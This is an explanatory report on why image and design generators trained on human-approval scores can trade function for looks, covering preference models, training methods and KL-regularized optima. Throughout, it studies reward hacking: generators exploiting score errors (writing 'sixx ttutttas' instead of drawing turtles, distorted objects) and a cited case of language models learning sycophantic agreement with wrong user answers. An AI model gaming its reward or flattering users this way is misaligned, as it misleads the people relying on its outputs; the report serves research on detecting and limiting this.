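# Why image and design generators trained for human approval can favor looks over function

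## How are image and design generators trained on human approval?

Image generators turn a written request into a picture, and design generators turn a similar request into something a person could build or use, such as a furnished room, a chair or a machine part. Developers train these models on human approval by adjusting them to produce more of what people like, or of what a second model predicts people would like. *HPSv3++* (2026), a paper on scoring generated images, describes this training as standard practice for image generators. Some developers of design generators now use the same methods.

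A generated design can look finished but be unusable. For example, a rendered living room may have warm light and matching materials but a sofa blocking the only door. In *Design-MLLM*, Yang, Mao and Wang (2026) found similar faults when they asked vision-language models (models that read images and text) to furnish rooms from a floor plan and a written brief, then used image generators to render the plans. About 40% of the layouts broke rules on the space a human body needs. Some coffee tables were within 300 mm of the sofa, although standard legroom is 400 to 450 mm, and other furniture obstructed the main path through the room. Some models wrote about maximizing natural light but put tall storage units in front of south-facing windows.

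### From noise to an image or a design

Most current image generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. Both learn by repairing damage. During training, a program mixes random noise into real images in varying proportions, and a neural network learns to undo the mixing. In the flow-matching version, the mixture at time t is

x(t) = (1 − t) · image + t · noise

where t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, the value of t and a text description, and learns to predict the direction that leads from the image to the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and takes a few dozen small steps in the opposite direction, consulting the network and the user's prompt at each one.

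The first stage of training teaches the network to produce pictures that resemble its training images. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* that this objective does not directly capture what people prefer, such as harmonious composition or faithfulness to the prompt. Training on human approval is meant to teach the network those preferences.

A picture is a grid of colored dots, so distances in it have to be estimated. Many design generators instead produce output that software can measure exactly. Yang and colleagues' system represents a room as a list of objects, each with a type, a material and six numbers that give the position and size of a box. Other generators produce 3D shapes or computer-aided design (CAD) programs, which are sequences of commands that construct a part with stated dimensions. *Learning an Interior Layout Policy in a Domain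 Specific Language Action Space* (2026) uses such measurements to score each layout by rule on whether furniture collides, crosses the room's boundary, stands in a forbidden area or blocks a walking route.

### Turning human choices into a score

People cannot rate every image that a model produces in training, so developers usually train a second model on a fixed collection of human judgments and use it to rate the images. This report uses "approval score" for any number that represents how much people like an output, whatever its source.

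The simplest measure of human approval is an aesthetic score. A well-known example is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) used in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. It builds on CLIP, a pair of networks that convert images and texts into lists of numbers so that an image and a fitting caption get similar numbers. The predictor computes a weighted sum of CLIP's numbers for an image, with weights fitted to 176,000 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. The highest-rated images were mostly artworks. The prompt is not an input to the predictor, so an attractive image gets no penalty for showing the wrong thing.

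Preference models learn from people's choices between outputs, and they take the prompt into account. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application that showed users two images for a prompt they had written and recorded which one they picked. The team then adjusted CLIP, which measures how well an image fits a prompt, to predict those picks, and called the result PickScore. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used trained annotators instead. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the third version of the Human Preference Score (HPS), replaced CLIP with a vision-language model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used the largest collection of these papers, made up of votes from Arena, a public leaderboard where users compare images blind.

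| Score | Human data | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 176,000 ratings | Attractiveness, from 1 to 10 |
| PickScore | 583,747 training examples from app users | Which image they preferred for their own prompt |
| ImageReward | 136,892 pairs from trained annotators | Match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then an overall ranking |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million pairs, from annotators and Midjourney users | For annotators: aesthetics, match to the prompt and coherence |
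| Arena reward model | About 5 million votes | Overall preference |

Some people in these procedures looked for structural faults, but only those visible in a picture, and nobody measured a clearance or put weight on a chair.

Most preference models turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If the model gives output A the score r(A) and output B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

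P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A is the warmly lit room with the blocked door and scores 2.0, while B is a plainer room with a clear door and scores 1.0. With a difference of 1, the formula gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, of being chosen. In training, the penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. After a choice of B, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

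The model's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and no particular score means "unusable." The model can also learn from a pair only about features that differ within it. If both rooms have a blocked door, the choice between them carries no information about doors.

Xu, Gao and colleagues describe a related effect in their annotation rules. Their annotators compared images first on match to the prompt, then on structural distortion, then on texture and finally on aesthetic appeal. When neither image had an obvious fault, as was usually the case with strong generators, annotators chose between them on texture and appeal. For the final system, annotators instead gave each image an absolute score from 1 to 5, and the model learned to predict that score. In their tests, the absolute scores led to better-looking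 images with fewer visual defects.

Kirstain and colleagues tested how well preference models predict people's choices between images, giving a full point for each correct prediction and half a point when only the prediction or only the user's answer was a tie. PickScore reached 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for human judges who had not written the prompts. The aesthetic predictor scored 56.8%, the same as guessing. Disagreement between people also limits how accurate these predictions can be, and the annotators for ImageReward agreed with one another on only about 65% of pairs. Compared with plain CLIP, PickScore often chose the more attractive image, sometimes even when that image was less faithful to the prompt.

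### Training the generator on the score

Developers can use a score in several ways to steer a generator toward higher-scoring outputs. These methods have different requirements for the score, which determine whether a test of function can replace it.

**Policy gradients** treat image generation as a series of decisions. In the method that Black and colleagues introduced, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), the model generates an image and the program records every intermediate stage. The score arrives only at the end. Because each denoising step includes some randomness, the program can calculate how likely the model was to take the step it took. It then changes the model's parameters in the direction

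Σ (gradient of the log-probability of each step) × (score of the finished image)

which makes the steps behind high-scoring images more likely. The method needs a single number per image and no access to how the number arose. Black and colleagues trained on the size of the compressed image file as readily as on the aesthetic predictor, and the output of a collision checker would serve equally well.

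Group-relative methods refine this idea by comparing outputs for the same prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, had the model generate a group of images for each prompt and gave every image an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

With scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4, so training favors the last image and discourages the first. Flow-matching models normally follow a fixed path once the starting noise is set, so there are no alternative steps to compare. Liu and colleagues therefore added randomness at each step without changing the overall distribution of images. They also reduced computation by using 10 steps per image in training instead of the 40 the finished model uses. Their method worked with both PickScore and rule-based rewards. On GenEval, a benchmark in which an object detector checks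 counts, colors and positions, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%.

The advantage is relative, like the Bradley–Terry score. If all four images show a blocked door and the reward reflects only appearance, the best-looking one still gets a positive advantage. Design generators that are language models can use the same procedure, with each generated token replacing a denoising step. The interior-layout system above combines this procedure with rule-based scores.

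**Backpropagation through the reward model** uses more information. A preference model is a neural network, so a program can compute how a slight change to each part of the image would change the score, and can trace that effect back into the generator. Xu, Liu and colleagues developed Reward Feedback Learning (ReFL) after observing that ImageReward's scores could distinguish good images from bad after about 30 of 40 denoising steps. ReFL therefore runs the early steps normally, stops at a random point among the last ten, predicts the finished image, scores it and sends the correction back through that one step.

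*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) showed that the correction can travel through every step, although limiting it to the last few worked better. The paper's method, DRaFT, raised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlignProp, which randomly varies how many steps the correction travels through. When the correction always traveled through every step, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training data.

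This faster method is less flexible because the score must be differentiable, meaning that a small change in the output must produce a small, computable change in the score. Yang and colleagues note that feasibility usually lacks this property, since a layout is either valid or invalid. Clark and colleagues observe that many rewards have workable smooth approximations. For instance, one could replace "the door opens" with the number of millimeters by which the sofa intrudes into the door's path, but someone has to write such a substitute for each rule.

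**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** does without a separate score. It trains the generator on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Let p be the probability that the tuned model gives an output, and p₀ the probability under a frozen copy of the original. For a preferred output W and a rejected output L, the loss, as *FlowCPO* (2026) sets it out, is

loss = −log σ( β [ log(p(W)/p₀(W)) − log(p(L)/p₀(L)) ] )

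where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry formula and β controls how closely the tuned model must stay to the original. The loss falls when the tuned model makes W more likely, relative to the original, than it makes L. Diffusion models offer no easy way to compute the probability of a whole image. The version for images, which *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) uses, therefore compares how accurately the tuned and original models remove noise from each picture.

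DPO needs only a winner and a loser from each pair of images, and a functional test could in principle determine which is which. But *OneReward* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a pair has no clear winner when one image is more attractive and the other has better structure. Whoever labels the pair has to decide which matters more before training starts.

DDPO, ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp date from 2023 and are now mostly of historical interest in their original form. Recent systems tend to use group-relative training and its successors. Xu, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2.0-RL this way, combining three rewards, for prompt match, aesthetic quality and portraits. Ban and colleagues used DiffusionNFT, which adds noise back to finished images and trains the network toward the high-scoring images and away from the low-scoring ones. It too needs only a number per image. Their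 reward combined the Arena preference model with checklists drawn from each prompt. The tuned version of the generator FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on Arena's leaderboard, so real users preferred its images. The older approaches are still being developed. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (2026) extends direct gradients to newer generators, and *Lens* (2026) describes DPO-style methods as relatively simple and stable. Many of these systems also include a KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model moves away from the original.

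### Looks, function and feasibility

"Looks" here means how attractive and convincing an output appears. "Function" means whether the thing does its job when someone builds or uses it. "Feasibility" is narrower than function. A design is feasible if it meets the hard constraints on building or using it, such as that doors must open and parts must not overlap. A feasible design may still function poorly, as when a reading chair fits the room but stands far from any light.

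Yang and colleagues define the goal for interior design as finding the design with the highest aesthetic value for the user's request, among those that pass every feasibility check. Ranking designs by an approval score alone leaves out the requirement that they pass those checks.

Three findings can appear to show that training on approval damages function, and each needs its own evidence. One is that a generator makes things that don't work. The 40% of layouts that were faulty is an example, but it does not show that training on approval caused the faults. Yang and colleagues tested general-purpose models and traced the faults mainly to ordinary training on web data. That training rewards plausible descriptions, and the data seldom includes geometric rules.

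Approval scores can also fail to penalize a fault. Researchers can test this without training a generator by scoring pairs of images that differ in that fault. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) scored 202 pairs, each with one clean image and one with visible structural defects. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs and the aesthetic predictor in 42%, compared with 50% expected by chance. ImageReward did better, at 68% with ties counted as half. The defects were visible errors such as distorted objects, so the result is only indirect evidence about function.

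The strongest claim, that training on approval made unworkable outputs more common, does not follow from the other two. If a score doesn't account for blocked doors, and attractive rooms have them no more often than plain ones, training on the score may not change how often doors are blocked. Unworkable outputs become more common when the features that raise the score also make a design less functional. Yang and colleagues describe one such conflict, in which a model adds decorative furniture to satisfy a request for "luxury" until the room is overcrowded. To establish the claim, a study has to run the same functional checks on a generator before and after approval training, and compare the change with that in a copy trained similarly but without the approval reward.

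## Why can a rising approval score mean a worse output?

Approval training turns small differences in score into large differences in how often a generator produces each kind of output. Whether the outputs become less functional depends on how score relates to function among the outputs the generator can make.

### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty tries to maximize

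J(p) = E_p[r(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here x is a possible output, such as one room layout. As in the DPO formula, p(x) and p₀(x) are its probabilities under the tuned and original generators, and β controls how closely the two must match. The approval score is r(x), and E_p[r(x)] is the average score of the tuned generator's outputs. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the tuned generator has moved from the original:

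KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / p₀(x) )

It is zero when the two generators behave identically, and it grows as the tuned generator concentrates on outputs that the original rarely produced. A small β leaves the tuned generator freer to move away from the original to raise its score.

The distribution that maximizes J is

p*(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs. Dividing by Z normalizes the result, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting p* into the objective shows why it is the optimum, because J(p) then becomes β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when p equals p*. DPO aims for the same optimum, as Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) note in *How to post-train on a surrogate*.

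He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, compare two outputs A and B at the optimum. Z cancels, leaving

p*(A) / p*(B) = [ p₀(A) / p₀(B) ] · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

Suppose 90% of the original generator's designs are workable and score 6.0, while 10% are unworkable but striking and score 6.5. At β = 0.5, the score gap of 0.5 multiplies the original 1-to-9 odds of an unworkable design by e, or about 2.7, so unworkable designs make up about 23% of outputs. At β = 0.1, the same gap multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148, and they make up about 94%.

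| | Unworkable share | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 10% | 6.05 |
| β = 1 | 15% | 6.08 |
| β = 0.5 | 23% | 6.12 |
| β = 0.2 | 58% | 6.29 |
| β = 0.1 | 94% | 6.47 |

A developer who watched only the average score would see steady improvement. The reward gap behind that improvement is modest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 0.5 means people choose the striking design 62% of the time. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress that, at the optimum, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability.

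In practice, designs within each group have a range of scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the general condition while studying why language models come to agree with users' false beliefs. Their result applies to any yes-or-no property of an output. If u is the original unworkable share, then at the optimum

change in unworkable share = u · (1 − u) · (m_u − m_w) / Z

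where m_u is the average of exp(r/β) over the original generator's unworkable designs and m_w is the same average over its workable ones. The unworkable share rises exactly when m_u is larger than m_w. Three routes to a high-scoring but unworkable design differ in how these two averages compare, and why.

### Blindness

If workable and unworkable designs receive the same scores in the same proportions, the approval score carries no information about whether a design works. Then m_u equals m_w, and the unworkable share is the same at every β.

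For example, suppose 90% of rooms have clear doors. Rooms with warm light score 7 and the rest score 6, and 30% of rooms have warm light, whether their doors are clear or blocked. Training at β = 0.5 raises the share with warm light from 30% to 76% and the average score from 6.3 to 6.76, but the share with clear doors stays at 90%. GX-Chen and colleagues make the same point about outputs with tied rewards. Training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged from the original model, so the rarer output stays rarer even when β is lowered.

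Even if training removed all variety, the expected share of workable rooms would not change. If training settled on one top-scoring room per prompt, chosen from those the original generator could make, that room would have a 90% chance of a clear door, so about 90% of rooms would be workable across many prompts.

Raters' inability to judge function therefore explains why approval training fails to improve it, but not why it would get worse. The formula describes only the ideal end point of training. A real training run could still damage function by accident, because the same parameters affect many features of a design.

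### Opposition

In the worked example, by contrast, the score is higher for designs that don't work. This can happen even when the preference model is accurate. If people prefer the striking designs, more votes will only measure that preference more precisely, and training will keep pushing the generator toward those designs.

Appearance and function conflict when they compete for the same resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this situation in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. People care about several attributes, a shared constraint limits how much of each is possible, and an AI system maximizes a measure that leaves some attributes out. They proved that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the system could still give up a little more of an omitted attribute in exchange for a measured one.

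The model's example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If each attribute starts at 5, the total is 20. A system that maximizes only the first two raises each to about 7.1 and lowers the other two to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total drops to about 14.

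The overcrowded "luxury" rooms that Yang and colleagues describe fit this model, since decorative furniture takes up floor space that people need for walking. A preference for warm light creates no such conflict because light takes up no floor. Raising a score that ignores function therefore makes function worse when the features that raise the score use up something that function needs.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the system optimizes the measure without limit and faces no penalty for leaving its starting point. They prove that the total loss can become arbitrarily large, but only if an attribute the measure omits can fall far enough. Their first theorem is less alarming, because a state with some attributes at their minimum can still be acceptable overall.

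In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug." They assume that an AI system divides limited effort among several qualities and that its evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the system then puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than is ideal.

The theorem does not show that approval training makes function worse, because it compares the trained system with the ideal, not with the system before training. Suppose looks and function matter equally, and the quality of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, so the ideal division is 50–50. If evaluating only looks halves the weight on function, function gets 20% of the effort. That is far below the ideal, but it is still an improvement if the system spent 10% on function before training.

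### Exploitation of errors

A preference model can also give a high score to something people would dislike. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the "genuine" reward, such as a true human rating, from the "nominal" reward that a model learns from a finite set of ratings. The two tend to agree on outputs like those in the training data, but may not elsewhere. Training on the nominal reward can therefore move the generator toward outputs where the score is wrong.

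The KL penalty limits how far training moves the generator from its original version. As the penalty's weight, β, shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the highest-scoring output that the original generator could produce. With no penalty, the optimum may be an output that the original could never produce, and the score is least reliable for such outputs.

Errors on rare outputs within the original generator's range are harder to rule out. Suppose 10% of outputs are unworkable designs, and all workable designs score 6.0. The preference model gives most unworkable designs 5.5 but mistakenly gives one in ten of them 7.0. Unworkable designs then average only 5.65, so the model appears to penalize them. Under weak optimization (β = 1), their share of outputs falls from 10% to about 8%. Under strong optimization (β = 0.1), it rises to more than 99%, because the few overrated designs dominate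 the average of exp(r/β). Shapira and colleagues describe the same reversal, in which average scores determine the direction of change under weak optimization, but a few extreme scores can decide it under strong optimization. Comparing the average scores of workable and unworkable designs can therefore miss this problem.

Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated this effect for a language model answering trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. They limited each reply to the correct answer or the user's, and used a judge instructed to reward agreement with the user. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, while the KL-optimal model, with β = 0.25 in the notation used here, was wrong 37.7% of the time.

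The researchers then corrected the judge's score on each answer they had labeled right or wrong. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, because wrong answers seldom appeared in the sample. When they used a rule that favored answers a trained model might come to overproduce, 256 labels reduced the error rate to 2.1%. The experiment shows that labeling a sample of typical outputs can leave a serious error almost uncorrected. Because the judge was deliberately biased, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary preference models make such errors.

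Better data can correct the score when it overrates an output that people would reject if they saw it. When approval and function conflict, the remedy has to be different, because people looking at the picture would approve of the output even though it functions worse.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as true value plus an error. A KL penalty may fail to contain this error if it is "heavy-tailed," meaning that extreme values are too common for an exponential curve to bound. A model can then reach any average score by producing hugely overrated outputs a tiny fraction of the time, with almost no KL penalty and no gain in true value over the original model. A heavy-tailed score also makes Z infinite, so the formula for the optimum no longer works. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) therefore makes a finite Z a condition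 of the formula.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises true value without limit if error and true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true value has no upper limit. They tested two reward models for language and found scores consistent with light tails. A score confined to a fixed range cannot produce the catastrophic case. These results offer limited reassurance for design. In the worked example, the scores are only 6.0 and 6.5, but function collapses because only unworkable designs get the extra half point, which violates the independence assumption.

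### How closely image generators follow the formula

The percentages above describe an ideal optimum, but a KL penalty does not automatically lead an image generator there. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the random noise from which each image starts. The usual penalty compares the paths that the tuned and original generators take from the same starting noise. Training can then favor the better-scoring images that a given starting noise can produce, but it cannot make a promising starting noise more common.

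*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) points out that the mismatch is worst in flow matching, where the starting noise normally determines the image. In theory, a strict penalty of this kind would then prevent any change. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that a particular schedule of added noise removes the dependence on the starting noise and restores the textbook optimum.

The right penalty strength also varies between models. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) trained two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with eight penalty strengths. The larger version, SDXL, produced high-quality images at a strength of 10. The smaller one broke down at that setting and did best at 0.1. Each setting required a separate training run of 32 GPU-hours.

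### The proof that reward hacking is inevitable

Jena and colleagues also offer a proof of "the inevitability of reward hacking." They use the term more narrowly than usual, to mean that a tuned generator comes to produce only a very small set of images.

The proof covers training with no KL penalty, where the only aim is to maximize the average score. It assumes that the generator can represent any distribution of images. The average score can't exceed the highest possible score, and it equals the highest only if every output gets that score. The optimal generator therefore produces only the top-scoring image for each prompt. If several images tie for the top score, any mixture of them is optimal, so the proof also assumes that the score has no broad plateau at its maximum.

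The argument applies to any reward, even a perfect one. If the reward measured exactly how well a chair supports a person, the optimal generator would produce the single best chair every time. Jena and colleagues would call that reward hacking, even though the chair would work as well as possible. The theorem therefore establishes a loss of diversity but not a loss of function.

One proposed remedy fails for the same reason. Clark and colleagues tried randomly switching off parts of the reward model during training, hoping to make its weaknesses harder to exploit. But averaging over the random choices gives a new reward function with its own maximum, and the generator collapses onto that maximum instead.

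Later work supports the central claim about diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces collapse to the aim of maximizing average reward, which a KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, but only in the sense that every output the original model could make keeps a probability above zero. That probability can be negligible. In the worked example, at β = 0.01, workable designs would make up less than one output in a billion billion.

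As an alternative to the KL penalty, Jena and colleagues propose Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG), which operates when the finished generator makes an image. At each denoising step t, the program combines the directions suggested by the original and tuned networks:

direction = γ(t) · original + (1 − γ(t)) · tuned

The weight γ(t) starts at 1, when the image is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end. Early steps settle the broad composition and later steps add detail, so the original network keeps the compositions varied while the tuned network refines the details. A user can adjust the schedule without retraining.

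In one study, 36 participants cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of images made with AIG and with DRaFT, the direct-gradient method described earlier. AIG won 77% to 87% of the votes on diversity, depending on the generator and preference model. Most votes on how well the images matched the prompt were ties. According to the paper, AIG works best for changes of style, where a high-scoring image is close to one the original model would have made, and does little for the number or position of objects.

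Jena and colleagues did not test function. If early steps also determine where furniture stands, AIG might limit how much approval training rearranges a room, but it would keep any blocked doors the original generator produced.

### Hackable in principle and harmful in practice

Other definitions of reward hacking are more relevant to function. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines it as a case where a proxy reward tracks the true reward under the original model's behavior, but optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward below the original model's level. He et al. use a similar test for image generators. If the true reward is the share of workable designs, it falls below the original level at every β in the worked example's table, but it does not with a blind score.

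Small errors in a reward can have large effects in other settings too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal. If the proxy gives even a modest reward for being in that state, the agent can maximize its proxy reward by staying there forever. That result depends on collecting rewards over many steps, whereas an image generator usually receives one score for a finished image.

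Skalse and colleagues proved the broadest impossibility result in 2022, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it. A proxy reward is "unhackable" if no change in behavior can raise it while lowering the true reward. When a model can vary its behavior continuously, as a generator can by adjusting its probabilities, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones, which score all behaviors equally, and those that rank all behaviors exactly as the true reward does. When a model can choose only from a finite set of behaviors, other unhackable proxies generally exist.

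An approval score for furniture is almost certainly hackable in this sense. Even the blind preference for warm light is hackable, because a generator could raise its score by making only warmly lit rooms with blocked doors. But the theorem shows only that such a change is possible. Training toward the KL optimum would not produce it, because warmly lit rooms with clear doors score just as well and are nine times as common in the original generator's output.

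## What happens to images when models are trained on preference scores?

Training an image generator on approval scores can change the style of its images. Black and colleagues rewarded a generator with the LAION aesthetic predictor, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts, and its naturalistic pictures turned into artistic drawings. The predictor's highest-rated training images were mostly artworks, so drawings scored well. The pictures also became more like cartoons when the reward measured only how well they matched prompts such as animals washing dishes or playing chess. Black and colleagues suggest this may be because such scenes are usually cartoons in the original training data, and because the vision-language model that described the images for scoring may have recognized simple cartoons more easily.

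Clark and colleagues found that training on version 2 of HPS made images more colorful and less photorealistic. It also added detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. With longer training on the aesthetic score, the generator produced very similar high-scoring images, much like the collapse that Prabhudesai and colleagues saw. Jena and colleagues proved that maximizing even a perfect reward reduces variety, so a loss of variety is little indication of a score's quality. Ignored instructions are better evidence that the score fails to measure something.

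In one early case, the score was clearly wrong. Black and colleagues trained a generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, and a vision-language model described each result. The generator began to write the number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

These reports rely largely on example images from the better stages of training. Black and colleagues chose by hand the last version of each model before its images began to deteriorate. *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual signs of deterioration as higher contrast and sharp but distorted features.

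### One generator, four rewards

Hong and colleagues compared the effects of different rewards on a single generator, Janus-Pro, which produces a picture as a sequence of tokens instead of by removing noise. They trained it separately on four rewards:

- version 2 of HPS
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects appear
- a vision-language model tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt
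- HPS and the object detector together.

The researchers tracked eight scores over about 3,000 training steps. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but the detector and prompt-matching scores fell. When the reward was the detector or prompt matching, those two scores rose, while HPS, the aesthetic score and a separate measure of image quality fell. PickScore and two other general measures did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the images still looked oversaturated.

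Scores in the HPS run also began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps, less than halfway through the planned training. Until then HPS had been rising, so a developer who watched only HPS would have seen progress, even though the detector score was already falling.

Each reward produced a distinct visual style. HPS led to vivid backgrounds and striking colors, while the detector and prompt-matching rewards led to plain scenes centered on the requested objects. All four rewards led to distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

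Hong and colleagues interpret the distortions as reward hacking, but training may not have caused them, since Janus-Pro may have drawn rackets badly from the start. The researchers report no human count of distorted images before and after training, but their own automatic measure of distortion did not improve meaningfully under any of the four rewards. That result fits the case where a score doesn't detect a fault, so training leaves the fault about as common as it was.

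### Scoring clean and distorted images

Hong and colleagues also scored their 202 pairs of clean and distorted images with the two other training rewards and their own ArtifactReward score. Both images in a pair come from the same prompt, and a tie counts as half.

| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Distorted image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
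| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Prompt-matching reward | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 43% and 57%. HPS falls inside that range, so the test provides no evidence that it detects these defects. The aesthetic predictor falls just below the range, which suggests a slight bias toward the distorted images. If that bias holds among a generator's ordinary outputs, training on the aesthetic score could make distortion more common. However, the researchers selected the pairs, so the figures may not apply to a random sample of outputs.

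The detector and the prompt-matching reward have a different weakness. They gave the clean and distorted images the same score in roughly 70% of pairs, and a tie does not push training toward the clean image. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher about three-quarters of the time. For a prompt that asked for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair, both rewards scored the two versions equally, and HPS scored the distorted one slightly higher, at 0.336 against 0.329.

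ImageReward did better than the other existing scores in the table. Its annotators rated fidelity as well as overall preference, which may have helped, but the test does not isolate the cause.

### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward to supply the missing penalty for distortion. It uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with no change to the model's parameters. The program shows it an image, asks whether the image contains unrealistic artifacts and reads off the probabilities of the answers "yes" and "no." The reward is

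ArtifactReward = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75.

The researchers tuned only the wording of the question, using about 200 labeled images. They started with a one-line question and collected the images the model misjudged. An automatic procedure used samples of those mistakes to diagnose the problem and rewrite the question. It kept the versions that best separated clean from distorted images, and repeated the process. One example of the final wording mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

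The 80% accuracy may be an overestimate. Neither the paper nor its supplement describes a separate set of test images, so the images used to tune the question may overlap with the 202 pairs. Tuning a question allows less memorization of examples than tuning millions of parameters, but choosing the best of many questions on a small set can still inflate the accuracy. Testing the chosen question on new pairs would show whether this happened.

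Stronger evidence comes from experiments that used ArtifactReward for training and a different measure to judge the results. Hong and colleagues added it to each of their four rewards and to T2I-R1, an existing training recipe that combines several rewards. They tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark in which the model GPT-4o rates images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. Realism scores improved in every case.

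### Realism rose in the small model and fell in the large one

Training on HPS did not consistently exchange realism for appeal. The WISE realism rating rose from 0.355 to 0.452 in the version of Janus-Pro with about 1 billion parameters, but fell from 0.547 to 0.475 in the version with about 7 billion.

| Generator | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, original | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
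| 1B, HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| 7B, original | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7B, HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

A second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned models as judges, shows the same split. After training on HPS, the smaller model's rating for perceived quality rose from 0.406 to 0.424, while the larger model's slipped from 0.439 to 0.436. The larger model's rating for match to the prompt also fell, from 0.542 to 0.521.

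A plausible explanation is that the smaller model had more room to improve. Its original images were poor enough that almost any change toward what people like would also have made them more realistic. The larger model started closer to the point where extra color and drama make images less realistic. Two model sizes are too few to confirm this, and the published tables give no error ranges.

A third benchmark, EvalAlign, is more relevant to structure because its "faithfulness" rating measures how well an image's content matches reality. Training on HPS lowered that rating slightly in both models, from 0.764 to 0.757 in the smaller and from 0.869 to 0.854 in the larger. The smaller model's gain in realism on WISE may therefore reflect better overall rendering without any improvement in the structure of its objects.

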